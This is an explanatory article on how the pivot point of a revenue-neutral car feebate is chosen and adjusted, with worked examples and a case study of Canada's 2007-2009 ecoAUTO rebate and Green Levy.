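# How the pivot point of a revenue-neutral feebate is set and reset

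## What a feebate is and what its pivot point does

A feebate charges a fee on products that perform worse than a dividing line and pays a rebate on products that perform better. The dividing line is called the pivot point, or by some authors the benchmark. The word "feebate" combines "fee" and "rebate"; *Feebates for Fuel Economy* (DeCicco, Geller and Morrill, 1993) uses it for a combined tax and subsidy on cars, with the fees falling on "guzzlers". The French name is *bonus-malus*, where the bonus is the rebate and the malus is the fee.

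Nearly all practical experience with feebates comes from new cars. France, Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands have run feebates based on carbon dioxide emissions, Canada ran one based on fuel consumption, and California's air regulator commissioned a long study of how one might work there. But the idea isn't limited to cars. Rivers and Schaufele (2014), in *New Vehicle Feebates*, mention electricity generation and road safety as other uses.

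A feebate usually applies once, when someone buys a new car. The buyer of a high-emission car pays a fee on top of the price, and the buyer of a low-emission car gets a rebate. In France in 2008, the rebate went up to €1,000 and the fee up to €2,600 (Durrmeyer, *Winners and Losers*, 2021). A government can also deal with manufacturers instead, settling with each one every quarter or every year. In *Best Practices for Feebate Program Design and Implementation*, written for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), German and Meszler (2010) point out that this removes most of the administrative cost, because nobody has to process millions of separate payments.

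A feebate is useful partly because car buyers do not bear the full cost of their cars' emissions, and partly because they seem to give little weight to fuel savings that arrive slowly and uncertainly over many years. It turns some of that distant benefit into a difference in price on the day of purchase. It also gives manufacturers a reason to improve their cars, since they gain by fitting a better gearbox if it costs less than the resulting improvement in fee or rebate. Two American studies that German and Meszler cite attribute only 5 and 10 percent of the total effect to buyers switching models, and the rest to better technology. That split depends on the size of the market. Bunch, Greene and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Design, Implementation, and Benefits of a Feebate Program*, modelled a scheme for California alone, roughly a tenth of the American car market, and found that most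 of the reduction came from switching, because one state's market is too small to make manufacturers redesign their cars.

### The formula

The simplest feebate has a single pivot point for all cars and a payment that varies in a straight line:

payment = rate × (emissions − pivot point)

Emissions here means the grams of CO2 the car emits per mile (or per kilometre) in the official test. The pivot point is in the same units. The rate is the amount the scheme charges or pays for each gram of difference between the two. A positive payment is a fee, and a negative one is a rebate.

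Bunch and colleagues give an example with a pivot point of 300 g/mile and a rate of $20 per g/mile, which they equate with a carbon price of roughly $200 per tonne. A car that emits 350 g/mile is 50 g/mile above the pivot point, so its buyer pays 20 × 50 = $1,000. For a car that emits 250 g/mile, the payment is −$1,000, which means the buyer receives $1,000. Some authors reverse the sign. In *Feebates*, an entry in the International Transport Forum's directory of climate measures, the formula subtracts the car's emissions from the pivot point, so a positive result is a rebate.

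Miles per gallon, the familiar American measure, is a bad basis for a feebate because a gain of one mile per gallon saves much more fuel in an inefficient car than in an efficient one. German and Meszler work this out for a reward of $10 per extra mile per gallon. Going from 15 to 16 mpg saves about 0.42 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 40 to 41 saves about 0.06. The scheme would pay $10 for either gain, and so nearly seven times as much per gallon saved in the second case. Grams of CO2 per mile avoid this problem because a reduction of one gram per mile is the same saving in any car.

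### Why the pivot point leaves the reward for a cleaner car unchanged

A stricter pivot point leaves a buyer's incentive to choose the cleaner of two new cars unchanged. German and Meszler show this with a 40-mpg petrol car, which emits 137.4 g/mile, and a 15-mpg petrol car, which emits 366.4 g/mile. They hold the rate at $18 per g/mile and try two very different pivot points. The last row of the table shows the government's net gain or loss if one buyer bought each car.

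| | Pivot point at 150 g/mile | Pivot point at 300 g/mile |
|---|---|---|
| 40-mpg car | rebate of $227 | rebate of $2,927 |
| 15-mpg car | fee of $3,896 | fee of $1,196 |
| Gap between the two cars | $4,123 | $4,123 |
| Government's net receipts from the pair | +$3,669 | −$1,731 |

The buyer who picks the 40-mpg car ends up $4,123 better off than the buyer who picks the other one, wherever the line is. (The emission figures as printed give $4,122; the odd dollar is rounding.) The algebra is short. Subtract one car's payment from the other's and the pivot point cancels:

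rate × (366.4 − pivot point) − rate × (137.4 − pivot point) = rate × (366.4 − 137.4)

The $4,123 gap depends only on the rate and the difference in emissions. It would be the same even if the pivot point were so low that every car carried a fee, or so high that every car earned a rebate. Likewise, at this rate, a manufacturer that cuts a model's emissions by 10 grams gains $180 per car, whether the car carries a fee or earns a rebate. To strengthen the incentive, a government has to raise the rate.

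This result depends on the feebate schedule being a straight line. It fails in schemes that apply the same fee or rebate across a range of emissions, because the position of the boundaries between ranges determines which improvements are rewarded.

### What the pivot point does decide

Raising the pivot point from 150 to 300 g/mile shifts every payment in the table by $2,700, which is 150 grams at $18 each. This has the same effect as giving every new-car buyer $2,700. The government makes $3,669 on the two cars at the lower pivot point and loses $1,731 at the higher one. At 251.9 g/mile, halfway between the two cars, one buyer pays $2,061, the other receives $2,061, and the government breaks even.

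The rate of a feebate sets the strength of the incentive, and the pivot point sets how costs and revenues are divided between the government and the car market as a whole, according to *User Guide Feebate Simulation Tool* (Schroten, Aarnink and colleagues, 2014), the manual for a spreadsheet that helps governments design feebates.

The pivot point determines whether the scheme is a tax, a subsidy or neither. The scheme is a tax that varies with emissions if the pivot point is below the emissions of the cleanest car on sale, and a subsidy if it is above those of the dirtiest. The American gas-guzzler tax is only the fee half of a feebate, since it charges manufacturers for passenger cars rated under 22.5 mpg but pays no rebates.

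People argue about whether a balanced feebate is a tax, mostly because opponents like to call it one. RMI, an American energy institute, says the fees are not a tax because buyers can avoid them by choosing another car. That argument is weak, since smokers can avoid tobacco duty by quitting and it is still a tax. German and Meszler argue more convincingly that a balanced feebate leaves the treasury with no net revenue. The fees from buyers of large cars fund the rebates for buyers of small ones.

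The balance also affects whether the scheme lasts. As cars get cleaner, a scheme made up only of fees brings in less each year, and one made up only of rebates costs more. German and Meszler consider both unsustainable. That seems too strong for fees, because falling revenue is a problem only if the government was counting on the money. A growing rebate bill is a problem for any government, and the rebates change fewer purchases than they appear to. *The eco-bonus-malus scheme*, a June 2026 study by the Institut des politiques publiques, a French policy research institute, used French registrations from 2022 and 2023 to estimate how buyers respond to the bonus. It puts the share of electric-car buyers who would have bought one without the subsidy at around 80 percent.

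### What "revenue neutral" means

A feebate is revenue neutral when the fees bring in as much as the rebates cost. If the feebate schedule is a single straight line, this happens when the pivot point equals the fleet average, which is the sales-weighted average emissions of new cars sold in a year.

Definitions of revenue neutrality vary slightly. RMI and the ITF both want the fees to cover the cost of running the scheme as well as the rebates, which requires a slightly stricter pivot point. Rivers and Schaufele distinguish a feebate, in which the fees on some cars pay for the rebates on others, from British Columbia's carbon tax, which was revenue-neutral because the province cut personal and corporate income taxes to match. Adamou, Clerides and Zachariadis (2013), in *Welfare Implications of Automobile Feebates*, add a variant for countries that already tax car registrations, where a reform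 can count as neutral if it raises the same total as the old tax, even though that total is well above zero.

A scheme that is forecast to balance can still fail to do so in practice, because the forecast relies on a guess about how buyers will respond to the new prices. Rivers and Schaufele therefore expect a government that cares about neutrality to keep adjusting the scheme.

Neutrality appeals mainly for political reasons. Many governments will not raise petrol taxes as high as economists recommend, and regional or city governments often cannot tax income, so they cannot cut income tax as compensation. A self-financing feebate requires neither a higher petrol tax nor an income tax cut. Schroten and colleagues add that a country with a small budget can sustain such a scheme for longer than a subsidy. Jenn and Sperling (2017), in *California Feebate*, had a similar aim for a richer place.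 They wanted more electric cars on California's roads at a lower cost to taxpayers.

Revenue neutrality may not be the best choice economically. Adamou and colleagues simulated feebates for Germany, using car sales from 2002 to 2008, and found that the revenue-neutral versions lowered total welfare because the environmental gain was worth less than the loss to buyers and manufacturers. Among schemes with the same rate for fees and rebates, welfare rose only when the pivot point was well below the fleet average, so that few cars earned a rebate and the state made money. For Ontario, however, Rivers and Schaufele estimate that a well-designed neutral scheme would have raised welfare by $81 million, against $16.5 million for the province's actual scheme, which raised revenue. These results come from different markets and models and don't settle the question, but they suggest that governments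 choose neutrality for budgetary and political reasons.

### The pivot point and the number of cars sold

The ICCT's claim that the pivot point has no effect on the incentive holds for people who have decided to buy a new car and are choosing which one, but not for people deciding whether to buy a new car or keep their old one. Moving the pivot point changes the price of every new car by the same amount, without changing the cost of keeping an old one. A generous pivot point makes new cars cheaper on average, and a strict one makes them more expensive.

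France's 2008 feebate is an example of a generous pivot point. The government meant the scheme to be revenue-neutral, but it cost money. Durrmeyer built a model of the French car market and compared the actual 2008 with a simulated 2008 without the feebate. The scheme raised sales by about 23,000 cars, or 1.9 percent, at a net cost of some €212 million, or roughly €170 for every new car sold. Average emissions per kilometre fell by 1.6 percent, but total annual emissions from new cars rose by about 12,000 tonnes of CO2, because more cars were sold and more of them were diesels, which people drive further. Whether the country as a whole emitted more depends on what the extra cars replaced. The 12,000-tonne increase stands if all the extra cars went to people who would otherwise not have been driving, but Durrmeyer's central assumption is that many replaced older, dirtier cars, which would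 save about 40,000 tonnes and more than offset the increase.

Rivers and Schaufele report a much larger estimate, by d'Haultfœuille and colleagues, that French sales rose 13 percent after the scheme began, though that work covers a single year and has no comparison group. The 13 percent is presumably relative to what sales would otherwise have been, since German and Meszler report that actual French sales fell by 0.7 percent between 2007 and 2008. Durrmeyer's smaller figure counts only the effect of prices, not any change in buyers' attitudes that the scheme may have caused. Neither figure separates the effect of the pivot point from that of the rate.

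Modelling for California produced the opposite result because Bunch and colleagues required the fees to cover administration and rebates on the zero-emission cars that the state already obliged manufacturers to sell. Fees therefore exceeded rebates across the rest of the market, and average prices rose. Total sales fell in every version they tried, reducing industry revenue by about 1 percent.

These effects are small compared with a $4,123 gap between two cars, but large enough to make total emissions rise even when average emissions fall, at least under Durrmeyer's less favourable assumptions. A government that sets the pivot point too generously can lose both money and some of the environmental benefit.

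To keep a feebate in balance, its administrators must set the pivot point before the scheme starts, based on a guess about what people will buy once the fees and rebates exist. They must then move the pivot point as cars improve, so an unchanged model can earn a rebate one year and a smaller rebate, or a fee, the next.

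## Setting the first pivot point

The formula for a neutral pivot point is short, but it requires a sales forecast, which is difficult to make. A government also has to decide whether to apply the same pivot point to every car.

### The balancing condition

Adding up the straight-line payments on all the cars sold in a year gives the government's net revenue. The emissions of those cars add up to the number of cars times the fleet average, so

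net revenue = rate × cars sold × (fleet average − pivot point)

Net revenue is zero only if the pivot point matches the fleet average for the year in which the scheme runs, because the fees and rebates apply to that year's cars. Officials already know the previous year's average, but it is based on cars that people bought without a feebate.

Suppose the buyers in some country choose among three models and buy a million new cars in the scheme's first year. The rate is €20 per g/km. The fleet average, and so the neutral pivot point, is

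(300,000 × 110 + 400,000 × 140 + 300,000 × 180) ÷ 1,000,000 = 143 g/km

| Model | Cars sold | Payment per car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 g/km | 300,000 | rebate of €660 | €198 million in rebates |
| 140 g/km | 400,000 | rebate of €60 | €24 million in rebates |
| 180 g/km | 300,000 | fee of €740 | €222 million in fees |

The buyers of the dirtiest model pay €222 million, and the other 700,000 buyers receive it. If the pivot point is wrong by one gram, the government gains or loses €20 million a year, which is €20 per car.

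The average has to come from the same official test figures that determine the payments. Emissions on the road are higher than those figures, by about 25 percent on average in an ICCT study cited by Schroten and colleagues. That gap weakens the link between the payments and the real environmental gain, but it does not affect the balance between fees and rebates.

The balancing condition also assumes that fees and rebates use the same rate. Denmark's 2007 feebate paid about $50 for each g/mi below the pivot point and charged about $13 for each g/mi above it, according to Bunch and colleagues. With rates like these, the neutral pivot point drops well below the fleet average. If the country in the example kept its €20 rate for rebates but charged €5 per gram in fees, the neutral pivot point for the same sales would be about 127 g/km. The condition also doesn't hold for feebates with steps or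 zero bands.

### Forecasting how buyers will respond

Suppose that in the year before the scheme, buyers in the same country bought 250,000 cars of the cleanest model, 400,000 of the middle one and 350,000 of the dirtiest. The average was then 146.5 g/km. A pivot point of 146.5 would balance the scheme if the feebate didn't change what people bought. But the feebate widens the price gap between the cleanest and the dirtiest model by €1,400. If 50,000 buyers switch from the dirtiest model to the cleanest, as intended, the average falls to 143 g/km and the government pays out €70 million more in rebates than it collects in fees.

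The designer therefore has to estimate in advance how buyers will respond, recompute the average with the new sales, move the pivot point to that average, and check whether the move has changed what people buy. Bunch and colleagues built this loop into their computer model of the car market. The model starts from the next year's emission targets, simulates sales under the feebate, and shifts all the pivot points down if the scheme loses money or up if it makes money. Revenue usually balanced after three or four rounds.

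A straight-line schedule should settle quickly, because moving the pivot point leaves the price gaps between new cars unchanged. In the example, lowering it from 146.5 to 143 raises the price of every new car by €70, or 0.35 percent for a €20,000 car. With a price elasticity of 0.4, a value Schroten and colleagues use to explain their simulation tool, demand falls by 0.14 percent, or about 1,400 cars. Even if all of these were the dirtiest model, the fleet average would move by only about 0.05 g/km, which is worth roughly €1 million.

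Repeating the calculation doesn't help if the estimate of buyers' price sensitivity is wrong, and good estimates are scarce. Schroten and colleagues designed their tool for developing countries but found studies of price sensitivity only for rich ones. They used figures from a 2004 study by the economist Andrew Kleit, which users can replace with better ones. Manufacturers' behaviour is even harder to predict, though it matters less in the first year. The tool assumes that manufacturers take three years to bring their improved technology fully to market.

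Announcing a feebate can also distort the data. Bunch and colleagues warn that, with advance notice, some people will hurry to buy a high-emission car before the fee starts, and others will put off buying a low-emission car until they can get the rebate. Both reactions raise the fleet average before the scheme and lower it afterwards. A pivot point based on the last few months before the start would therefore be too generous even if the feebate had no lasting effect on what people buy.

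### The margin for costs and mistakes

If fees are also to cover administration, the pivot point becomes

pivot point = fleet average − administrative cost ÷ (rate × cars sold)

Suppose administration in the example costs €10 million a year. Lowering the pivot point by one gram raises €20 million, so it has to fall by half a gram, to 142.5 g/km. Each buyer then pays €10 more in fees or receives €10 less in rebates. Fees total €225 million and rebates €215 million.

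A larger margin protects against a bad forecast. Schroten and colleagues recommend setting the pivot point slightly on the strict side, especially in the early years, to build up a reserve. They call this protection "costless", but that is true only for the government, since car buyers pay for it. A designer who thinks the forecast could be off by two grams needs a margin of €40 million, or €40 per car. German and Meszler suggest, as an alternative, that the government or another body lend the scheme money until the next reset. They also point out that if resets will be rare, the first pivot point must bring in an early surplus to pay for larger rebates later.

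A generous first pivot point can prevent emissions reductions as well as lose money. The ITF cites studies of the French feebate that concluded a properly set pivot point would have reduced emissions.

### Starting from the fleet average or from an emission standard

For the first year, German and Meszler suggest estimating the pivot point from either the average emissions of the existing fleet or an existing emission standard. The main weakness of the fleet average is that it's out of date. It leaves out both the response to the feebate and any improvement that would have happened anyway, so it's usually too high and leads to a deficit.

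An emission standard covers future cars, but it's a target that manufacturers can miss. In 1995 the EU set a goal of 140 g/km for 2008, which manufacturers did not reach. Manufacturers can also comply with a standard while the measured average stays above it. American rules for 2016 targeted an average of 250 g/mi, but Bunch and colleagues projected 254 g/mi for California because manufacturers could count credits for better air conditioning and for cars that run on ethanol blends. At the study's rate of $20 per g/mi, a feebate with its pivot point set at the standard would have collected a surplus of about $80 per car.

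When Norway added rebates to its carbon-based registration tax in January 2009, it set the pivot point at 120 g/km. Bunch and colleagues say it picked that number because it was the EU's original voluntary target for 2012. Norway is not an EU member, but the figure was familiar. It was also stricter than Denmark's 150 g/km. In the three-model example, a pivot point of 120 g/km would give buyers of the cleanest model €200 each and leave the government with a surplus of €460 million. Norway could accept a surplus like that because its feebate was part of a tax meant to raise general revenue. A government that has promised revenue neutrality can't copy a target this way unless it expects buyers to meet it in the first year.

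For a revenue-neutral scheme, the better starting point is the latest fleet average, reduced by the expected response. A standard is still useful evidence of how fast cars are likely to improve. Schroten and colleagues note that a country with no standard of its own can look at the standards of the countries that export cars to it.

### One pivot point for all cars, or one for each class

With a single pivot point, every car that emits 140 g/km gets the same treatment, whether it's a small hatchback or a seven-seater. A class-based scheme has separate pivot points for categories such as passenger cars and sport utility vehicles (SUVs). This changes what buyers gain by moving from one class to another. For two cars in different classes,

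gap in payments = rate × (difference in emissions − difference in pivot points)

German and Meszler give an example with a pivot point of 250 g/mi for SUVs and 200 g/mi for passenger cars. The buyer of an SUV that emits 250 g/mi pays nothing, but the buyer of a passenger car with the same emissions pays a fee, which would be $900 at a rate of $18 per g/mi. A buyer who switches from that SUV to a car that emits 200 g/mi gains nothing from the feebate, but would gain $900 under a single pivot point.

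The reward for improving a given model is the same in either class, so the two American studies that German and Meszler cite found that adjusting for class or size lowers the total effect by at most 5 to 10 percent. The reduction is larger where the effect depends mainly on buyers switching models, as in Bunch and colleagues' modelling for California.

Class-based pivot points would redistribute the money in the three-model example. The two cleaner models would form a class of smaller cars and the third a class of large cars, with each pivot point set at the average of its class.

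| | One pivot point (143 g/km) | Two pivot points (127.1 and 180 g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller car, 110 g/km | rebate of €660 | rebate of €343 |
| Smaller car, 140 g/km | rebate of €60 | fee of €257 |
| Large car, 180 g/km | fee of €740 | no payment |
| Total fees and total rebates | €222 million each | €103 million each |

Both versions are revenue-neutral, but in the second, the buyer of the 140-gram car pays a fee while the buyer of the 180-gram car pays nothing.

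From July 2006 the Netherlands based its feebate on an energy label that compared each car with others of similar size. A car more than 20 percent more efficient than its size class got label A and a rebate of €1,000. Label B earned a €500 rebate, label C had no rebate or fee, and fees ran from €135 for label D to €540 for label G. According to Bunch and colleagues, Dutch research found that people thought the system too complicated and disliked seeing a large, high-emission car earn a rebate while a smaller, cleaner one carried a fee. In 2010 the government replaced the feebate with a registration tax that used a single threshold of about 110 g/km and paid no rebates.

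Public dislike was only part of the reason for the change; the scheme also lost money. The government had designed it to be revenue-neutral, but Schroten and colleagues report that it cost €42 million in its first year and a half. At the 2006 amounts, paying for one A-label rebate took the fees from more than seven D-label cars. In 2008 the government roughly tripled the fees and raised the rebates by 40 percent.

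The scheme had a small effect on emissions. Schroten and colleagues summarise three evaluations, in which the estimated improvement in the efficiency of new cars due to the scheme ranges from 0.2 to 1 percent. The ITF cites a study's estimate that the later Dutch purchase tax reduced the emissions of new cars in 2013 by around 4 g/km. The amounts of money changed along with the design, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the size classes.

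Fairness is also the main complaint against a single pivot point. Large families and self-employed tradespeople may need a big vehicle and have no cleaner one to switch to. Makers of large cars object that the scheme moves money from them to makers of small cars. In 2005, David Greene and colleagues modelled schemes with 2 to 11 vehicle classes, each with its own pivot point, and found that classes spread the burden more evenly among manufacturers. France kept its single schedule and responded to the complaint about large families by adding subsidies for them. That seems the better answer for families, because it helps those who need large cars without making the cars cheaper for everyone else.

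Class-based pivot points are easier to balance when buyers switch between classes. Suppose 70,000 buyers of the large car in the example switch to the two smaller models, in the same proportions as existing buyers. A single pivot point of 143 g/km would then produce a deficit of €74 million, while the two class-based pivot points would still balance. However, the class-based scheme gives buyers much less reason to switch. It also requires a separate forecast for each class, and manufacturers gain if they can get a model into a class with a more lenient pivot point. The legal boundaries between classes can also change. From 2011, American fuel-economy rules counted minivans and SUVs without four-wheel drive as passenger cars, after years of treating them as light trucks.

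### Pivot points that vary with size or weight

A size-based scheme avoids sharp boundaries by raising the pivot point gradually as cars get bigger. The American emission standards for 2012 to 2016 did this with a car's footprint, which is the distance between its axles multiplied by the distance between its left and right wheels. The standards had one curve for cars and another for light trucks, and Bunch and colleagues count hundreds of pivot points in a feebate based on these curves.

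Schroten and colleagues use a simpler formula, shown here for weight:

adjusted pivot point = pivot point × (1 + 0.6 × (car's weight − average weight) ÷ average weight)

The factor of 0.6 comes from the EU's emission rules. In one example, the basic pivot point is 150 g/km, the average car weighs 1,800 kg and the rate is $30 per g/km. A 1,600 kg car gets a pivot point of 140 g/km. If it emits 60 g/km, its rebate is $2,400, compared with $2,700 without the weight adjustment.

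Weight is a poor choice because making cars lighter is one of the main ways to cut their emissions. Under this formula, taking 180 kg out of a car lowers its pivot point by 9 g/km. Bunch and colleagues reproduce one set of engineering estimates in which each 5 percent cut in weight improves fuel economy by 3.2 percent. At that rate, taking 180 kg out of an 1,800 kg car that emits 150 g/km would save about 9 g/km, so the lower pivot point would cancel almost all of the reward for making the car lighter. German and Meszler prefer to adjust for size because that keeps the reward intact, as do Schroten and colleagues, although adjusting for size also rewards making a car bigger.

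The adjustments average out to zero across the fleet, so the basic pivot point still has to equal the fleet average. But the designer also has to forecast the average size or weight of new cars. If the cars in the three-model example turned out 1 percent heavier than forecast, the adjusted pivot points would be about 0.86 g/km too high on average, and the government would lose €17 million.

Most governments have preferred a simpler design with a single threshold. All eight of the emission-based registration and annual car taxes that Bunch and colleagues reviewed used one, as did three of the four feebates then operating. In *Sustainable EV Market Incentives*, a later review of European schemes, Ramji, Fulton and Sperling (2024) also favour simplicity and conclude that basing the fee on one measure, such as CO2 emissions, can be effective.

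## Steps and zero bands: Canada's scheme of 2007 to 2009

A straight-line feebate has one pivot point. Several governments, including France's, have instead used step schedules, in which every car within a bracket gets the same fee or rebate. Some schemes also have a zero band in the middle, where buyers neither pay a fee nor receive a rebate. A scheme with both has several thresholds instead of one pivot point. Rebates stop at one level, fees start at another, and the amounts change at others. Canada's federal feebate, which began in March 2007, worked this way, and its zero band covered most of the market.

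### The thresholds

The scheme combined a rebate called ecoAUTO with a fee called the Green Levy. Both rated vehicles by litres of fuel used per 100 km, so a lower rating was better. City driving counted for 55 percent of the rating and highway driving for 45 percent. The table shows what the buyer of a passenger car received or paid, in Canadian dollars.

| Fuel consumption (L/100 km) | Payment |
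|---|---|
| 6.5 or less | rebate of $1,000, $1,500 or $2,000 |
| above 6.5 but below 13 | nothing |
| 13 to under 14 | fee of $1,000 |
| 14 to under 15 | fee of $2,000 |
| 15 to under 16 | fee of $3,000 |
| 16 or more | fee of $4,000 |

Light trucks, which included minivans and SUVs, had an easier rebate threshold of 8.3 L/100 km, so an SUV rated at 8.3 earned at least $1,000 while a car rated at 6.6 earned nothing. Under Transport Canada's official guidelines, *ecoAUTO Rebate Program*, vehicles that could run on a blend of up to 85 percent ethanol also qualified if they used no more than 13 litres of that blend per 100 km. The levy exempted pickup trucks.

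Few vehicles qualified for a rebate or were subject to the fee. *Deals on Wheels* (Banerjee 2007), an analysis for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, counted 10 car models and nine light-truck models that met the ordinary rebate thresholds in the 2006 and 2007 model years, plus four ethanol-capable models. Finance officials estimated that about 3 percent of vehicles on the market would earn a rebate and about 5 percent would be charged the fee, leaving about 92 percent in the zero band.

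### No incentive inside a bracket, a large one at its edge

Banerjee puts the scheme's rate at $1,000 per L/100 km, which is the size of each step in the levy. The next table compares the scheme with a straight-line feebate at that rate.

| Change in a car's rating (L/100 km) | Reward under a straight line | Reward under Canada's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 to 6.5 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 12.9 to 6.6 | $6,300 | $0 |
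| 13.0 to 12.9 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 13.9 to 13.0 | $900 | $0 |
| 19.3 to 16.0 | $3,300 | $0 |

Someone who chose a car rated at 6.6 over one rated at 12.9 would burn about half as much fuel but get nothing from the scheme. Banerjee criticises the zero band for this reason, and because it gave manufacturers little incentive to keep improving the cars inside it.

At the edge of a bracket the incentive is too strong. For a driver who covers 20,000 km a year, going from 6.6 to 6.5 L/100 km saves 20 litres of petrol a year, or $20 at the price of $1 a litre that Banerjee uses in an example. The rebate for that improvement was at least $1,000. A manufacturer could profitably spend several hundred dollars per car to make it, and would then earn nothing from further improvements unless they moved the car into the next bracket.

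Ontario's older feebate had a similar defect on a smaller scale. According to Banerjee, about 90 percent of cars sold there carried the same $75 fee, so most buyers would have paid it whichever car they chose.

With steps and zero bands, buyers can look up a fixed amount in a short table, officials have fewer payments to process, and most car buyers have no reason to object because the scheme doesn't affect them. A cap also limits what the government can owe on any one car. But these features removed most of the incentive from Canada's scheme.

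### How thresholds affect the balance

In a scheme with steps, the fleet average is no longer enough to find the balance. The calculation becomes

net revenue = sum over all brackets of (payment in the bracket × vehicles sold in the bracket)

If every car rated at 12 L/100 km improved to 8, the fleet average would fall a lot but net revenue wouldn't change, because those cars would stay in the zero band.

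A small improvement in one popular car can matter more. Suppose a model rated at 6.6 sells 20,000 a year, and its maker lowers the rating to 6.5. The government would then owe $20 million a year in new rebates, compared with $2 million under a straight line at the same rate. If officials tightened the threshold from 6.5 to 6.4 to recover the money, every model rated at 6.5 would lose its rebate. If they loosened it to 6.6 instead, they would owe new rebates only on models rated at exactly 6.6.

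The balance between fees and rebates is hard to estimate from the finance officials' percentages alone, because the amount for each vehicle depended on its bracket. Out of every 100 vehicles, five would pay a fee of $1,000 to $4,000 each, and three would earn a rebate of $1,000 to $2,000 each. Fees could therefore total $5,000 to $20,000, and rebates $3,000 to $6,000, leaving anything from a $1,000 deficit to a $17,000 surplus.

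Banerjee thought the scheme's shape might make it hard to keep fees and rebates balanced. The paper suggests applying the feebate to more vehicles and slightly adjusting the pivot point and rates from year to year, but warns that these adjustments make planning harder for manufacturers.

### Two halves under separate management

Transport Canada ran the rebate with Service Canada, which delivers federal benefits. Buyers had to post a form to a processing centre in Calgary, with copies of the sales agreement and the registration. Transport Canada (2007) released the form on 1 October 2007, although purchases had qualified since 20 March. The earliest buyers had to wait more than six months to apply, which must have weakened a policy meant to change the price people see on the day they buy.

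The Canada Revenue Agency administered the levy as an excise tax and sent its notice about it to licensed manufacturers, wholesalers and importers. The rebates came out of Transport Canada's budget. This division made it easy to end either the levy or the rebates and keep the other.

### Near misses

The best-known complaint was that the Toyota Yaris qualified for a rebate while the Honda Fit, another small car, didn't. Autoblog, a car news site, objected that cars just above and just below an arbitrary cutoff might use about the same amount of fuel in real driving. Under a straight-line schedule, the Fit would have received $100 less than the Yaris for each tenth of a litre between their fuel consumption ratings, and Honda would have had much less reason to complain.

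The Canadian Automobile Dealers Association supported incentives for efficient technology but called the 6.5-litre threshold arbitrary. Its spokesman, Huw Williams, told Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper, that some vehicles narrowly missed it because of safety requirements. The association wanted the government to remove the federal sales tax on new vehicles instead.

A manufacturer also has the most to gain from retuning a car that narrowly misses a threshold. Banerjee, Investment Executive and Autoblog describe no model that a manufacturer retuned to cross one of the Canadian thresholds. Manufacturers had little time to do so, because the government introduced the scheme without a phase-in period and announced the end of the rebate eleven months later. Banerjee also sees less incentive to redesign a model just for Canada, which, like California, is a small part of the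 market for most models. Small adjustments take less time and money than a redesign, though, so a longer-lived scheme with the same thresholds would probably have produced some.

### The forecast and the outturn

Investment Executive reported in October 2007 that the government expected to spend up to $160 million on rebates over two years and collect $215 million from the levy, which would have left a surplus of at least $55 million.

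The rebates cost about 20 percent more than the top of the forecast. The Government of Canada's *Canada National Reporting to CSD-18/19*, a report to the United Nations, puts the total at $191.2 million for just over 169,800 vehicles, and Transport Canada's *Departmental Performance Report 2008-2009* (2009) gives nearly the same figures. The average rebate was therefore about $1,126. Since the next amount above the $1,000 minimum was $1,500, no more than about a quarter of the vehicles can have qualified for more than the minimum, so most of the money went to vehicles at the lowest level.

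These documents do not give the levy's revenue for the same two years, and the summary revenue table in the Receiver General for Canada's *Public Accounts of Canada* (2009), the government's annual accounts, has no separate line for it. According to a University of California review, rebates exceeded fees, which would have happened if the levy had fallen more than 11 percent short of its forecast. But nobody can calculate the deficit without a figure for the levy.

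In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a Finance Department official told parliamentarians in the session of 2011 to 2013 that the levy was generating about $30 million a year. To cover the rebates, it would have needed to raise about $96 million a year. If it had raised only $30 million a year from the start, the two-year deficit would have been about $131 million. This is only an illustration, because revenue may well have been higher early on, before buyers and manufacturers had adjusted.

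The steps don't fully explain the overspending on rebates. Transport Canada's performance report describes record oil prices in 2008, followed by a recession. Expensive petrol pushes buyers towards small cars whether or not a feebate exists. Under a feebate, this shift increases total rebate payments and reduces fee revenue.

General Motors Canada claimed that the levy had no effect on sales. In a report that Investment Executive quotes, it said that the SUV market had kept growing, that SUVs carrying the maximum $4,000 levy had outsold those without it, and that other incentives in the market had cancelled out the feebate's effect. GM had an obvious interest in the argument, and its report covered only the first months. If GM was right, the levy was failing as an environmental policy but should have been raising the expected revenue.

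### Why the rebate ended and the levy stayed

The finance minister, Jim Flaherty, announced in the budget of 26 February 2008 that the rebate would not be extended beyond its initial two years, and it closed on 31 March 2009. He also announced $250 million over five years to help the car industry develop greener technology.

The deficit is a weak explanation for this decision. Applications had been open for less than five months, so the government had only partial results. The programme also didn't run out of money. Transport Canada spent $49 million less than it was authorised to spend in 2008–09 because of the way the programme ended. The government may have worried about rising costs, but the published record doesn't show that it ended the rebate for that reason.

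Industry pressure explains more of the decision to end ecoAUTO. Jones (2008), in *Canada Kills ecoAUTO Program, Rebates to End for Fuel Efficient Vehicles*, attributes the decision to complaints and pressure from carmakers, and Autoblog says that almost nobody was entirely happy with the programme. Both are brief reports on car websites, and neither gives an inside account of the decision. Still, the programme's replacement fits their explanation, since it moved federal support from car buyers to the industry. Banerjee had also criticised the government for starting the scheme without adequate consultation, and noted that simulations of feebates generally predicted that the three big North American carmakers would lose market share.

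Industry pressure alone can't explain why the rebate ended, because GM had also attacked the levy, which survived. The rebate's design probably made it an easier target. Its threshold gave Honda a grievance against a scheme that should have favoured makers of small cars, and moving the threshold to include the Fit would have left another model just short of it. A straight-line feebate would still have angered makers of large vehicles, but more of their competitors would have supported it.

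According to the government, the rebate was an interim measure until new fuel-efficiency standards took effect for 2011 models. This is plausible, though the rebate ended well before those standards were due, and the government announced the next day that it was still developing the regulations.

The levy had no such end date. Samson and Rose-Carswell (2016), in *Making the Federal Excise Tax on Fuel Inefficient Vehicles More Effective*, a study for the Quebec environmental group Équiterre, note that it had replaced an older tax on heavy vehicles, so abolishing it would have left the government without either tax. The levy affected few buyers. By 2015 it fell mainly on luxury and performance cars, along with three SUVs. The buyer of a Lamborghini that cost more than $400,000 and used 19.3 L/100 km paid a levy of $4,000, less than 1 percent of the price.

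### The levy since 2009

Canada has had only the fee half of its feebate since the rebate ended. In 2016 the thresholds and amounts had not changed since 2007, and pickups were still exempt, although two pickup models were the country's best-selling passenger vehicles. Samson and Rose-Carswell recommended taxing more vehicles and charging more for expensive ones. They estimated that this would raise an extra $200 million to $600 million a year and cut annual emissions by 1 to 2 million tonnes.

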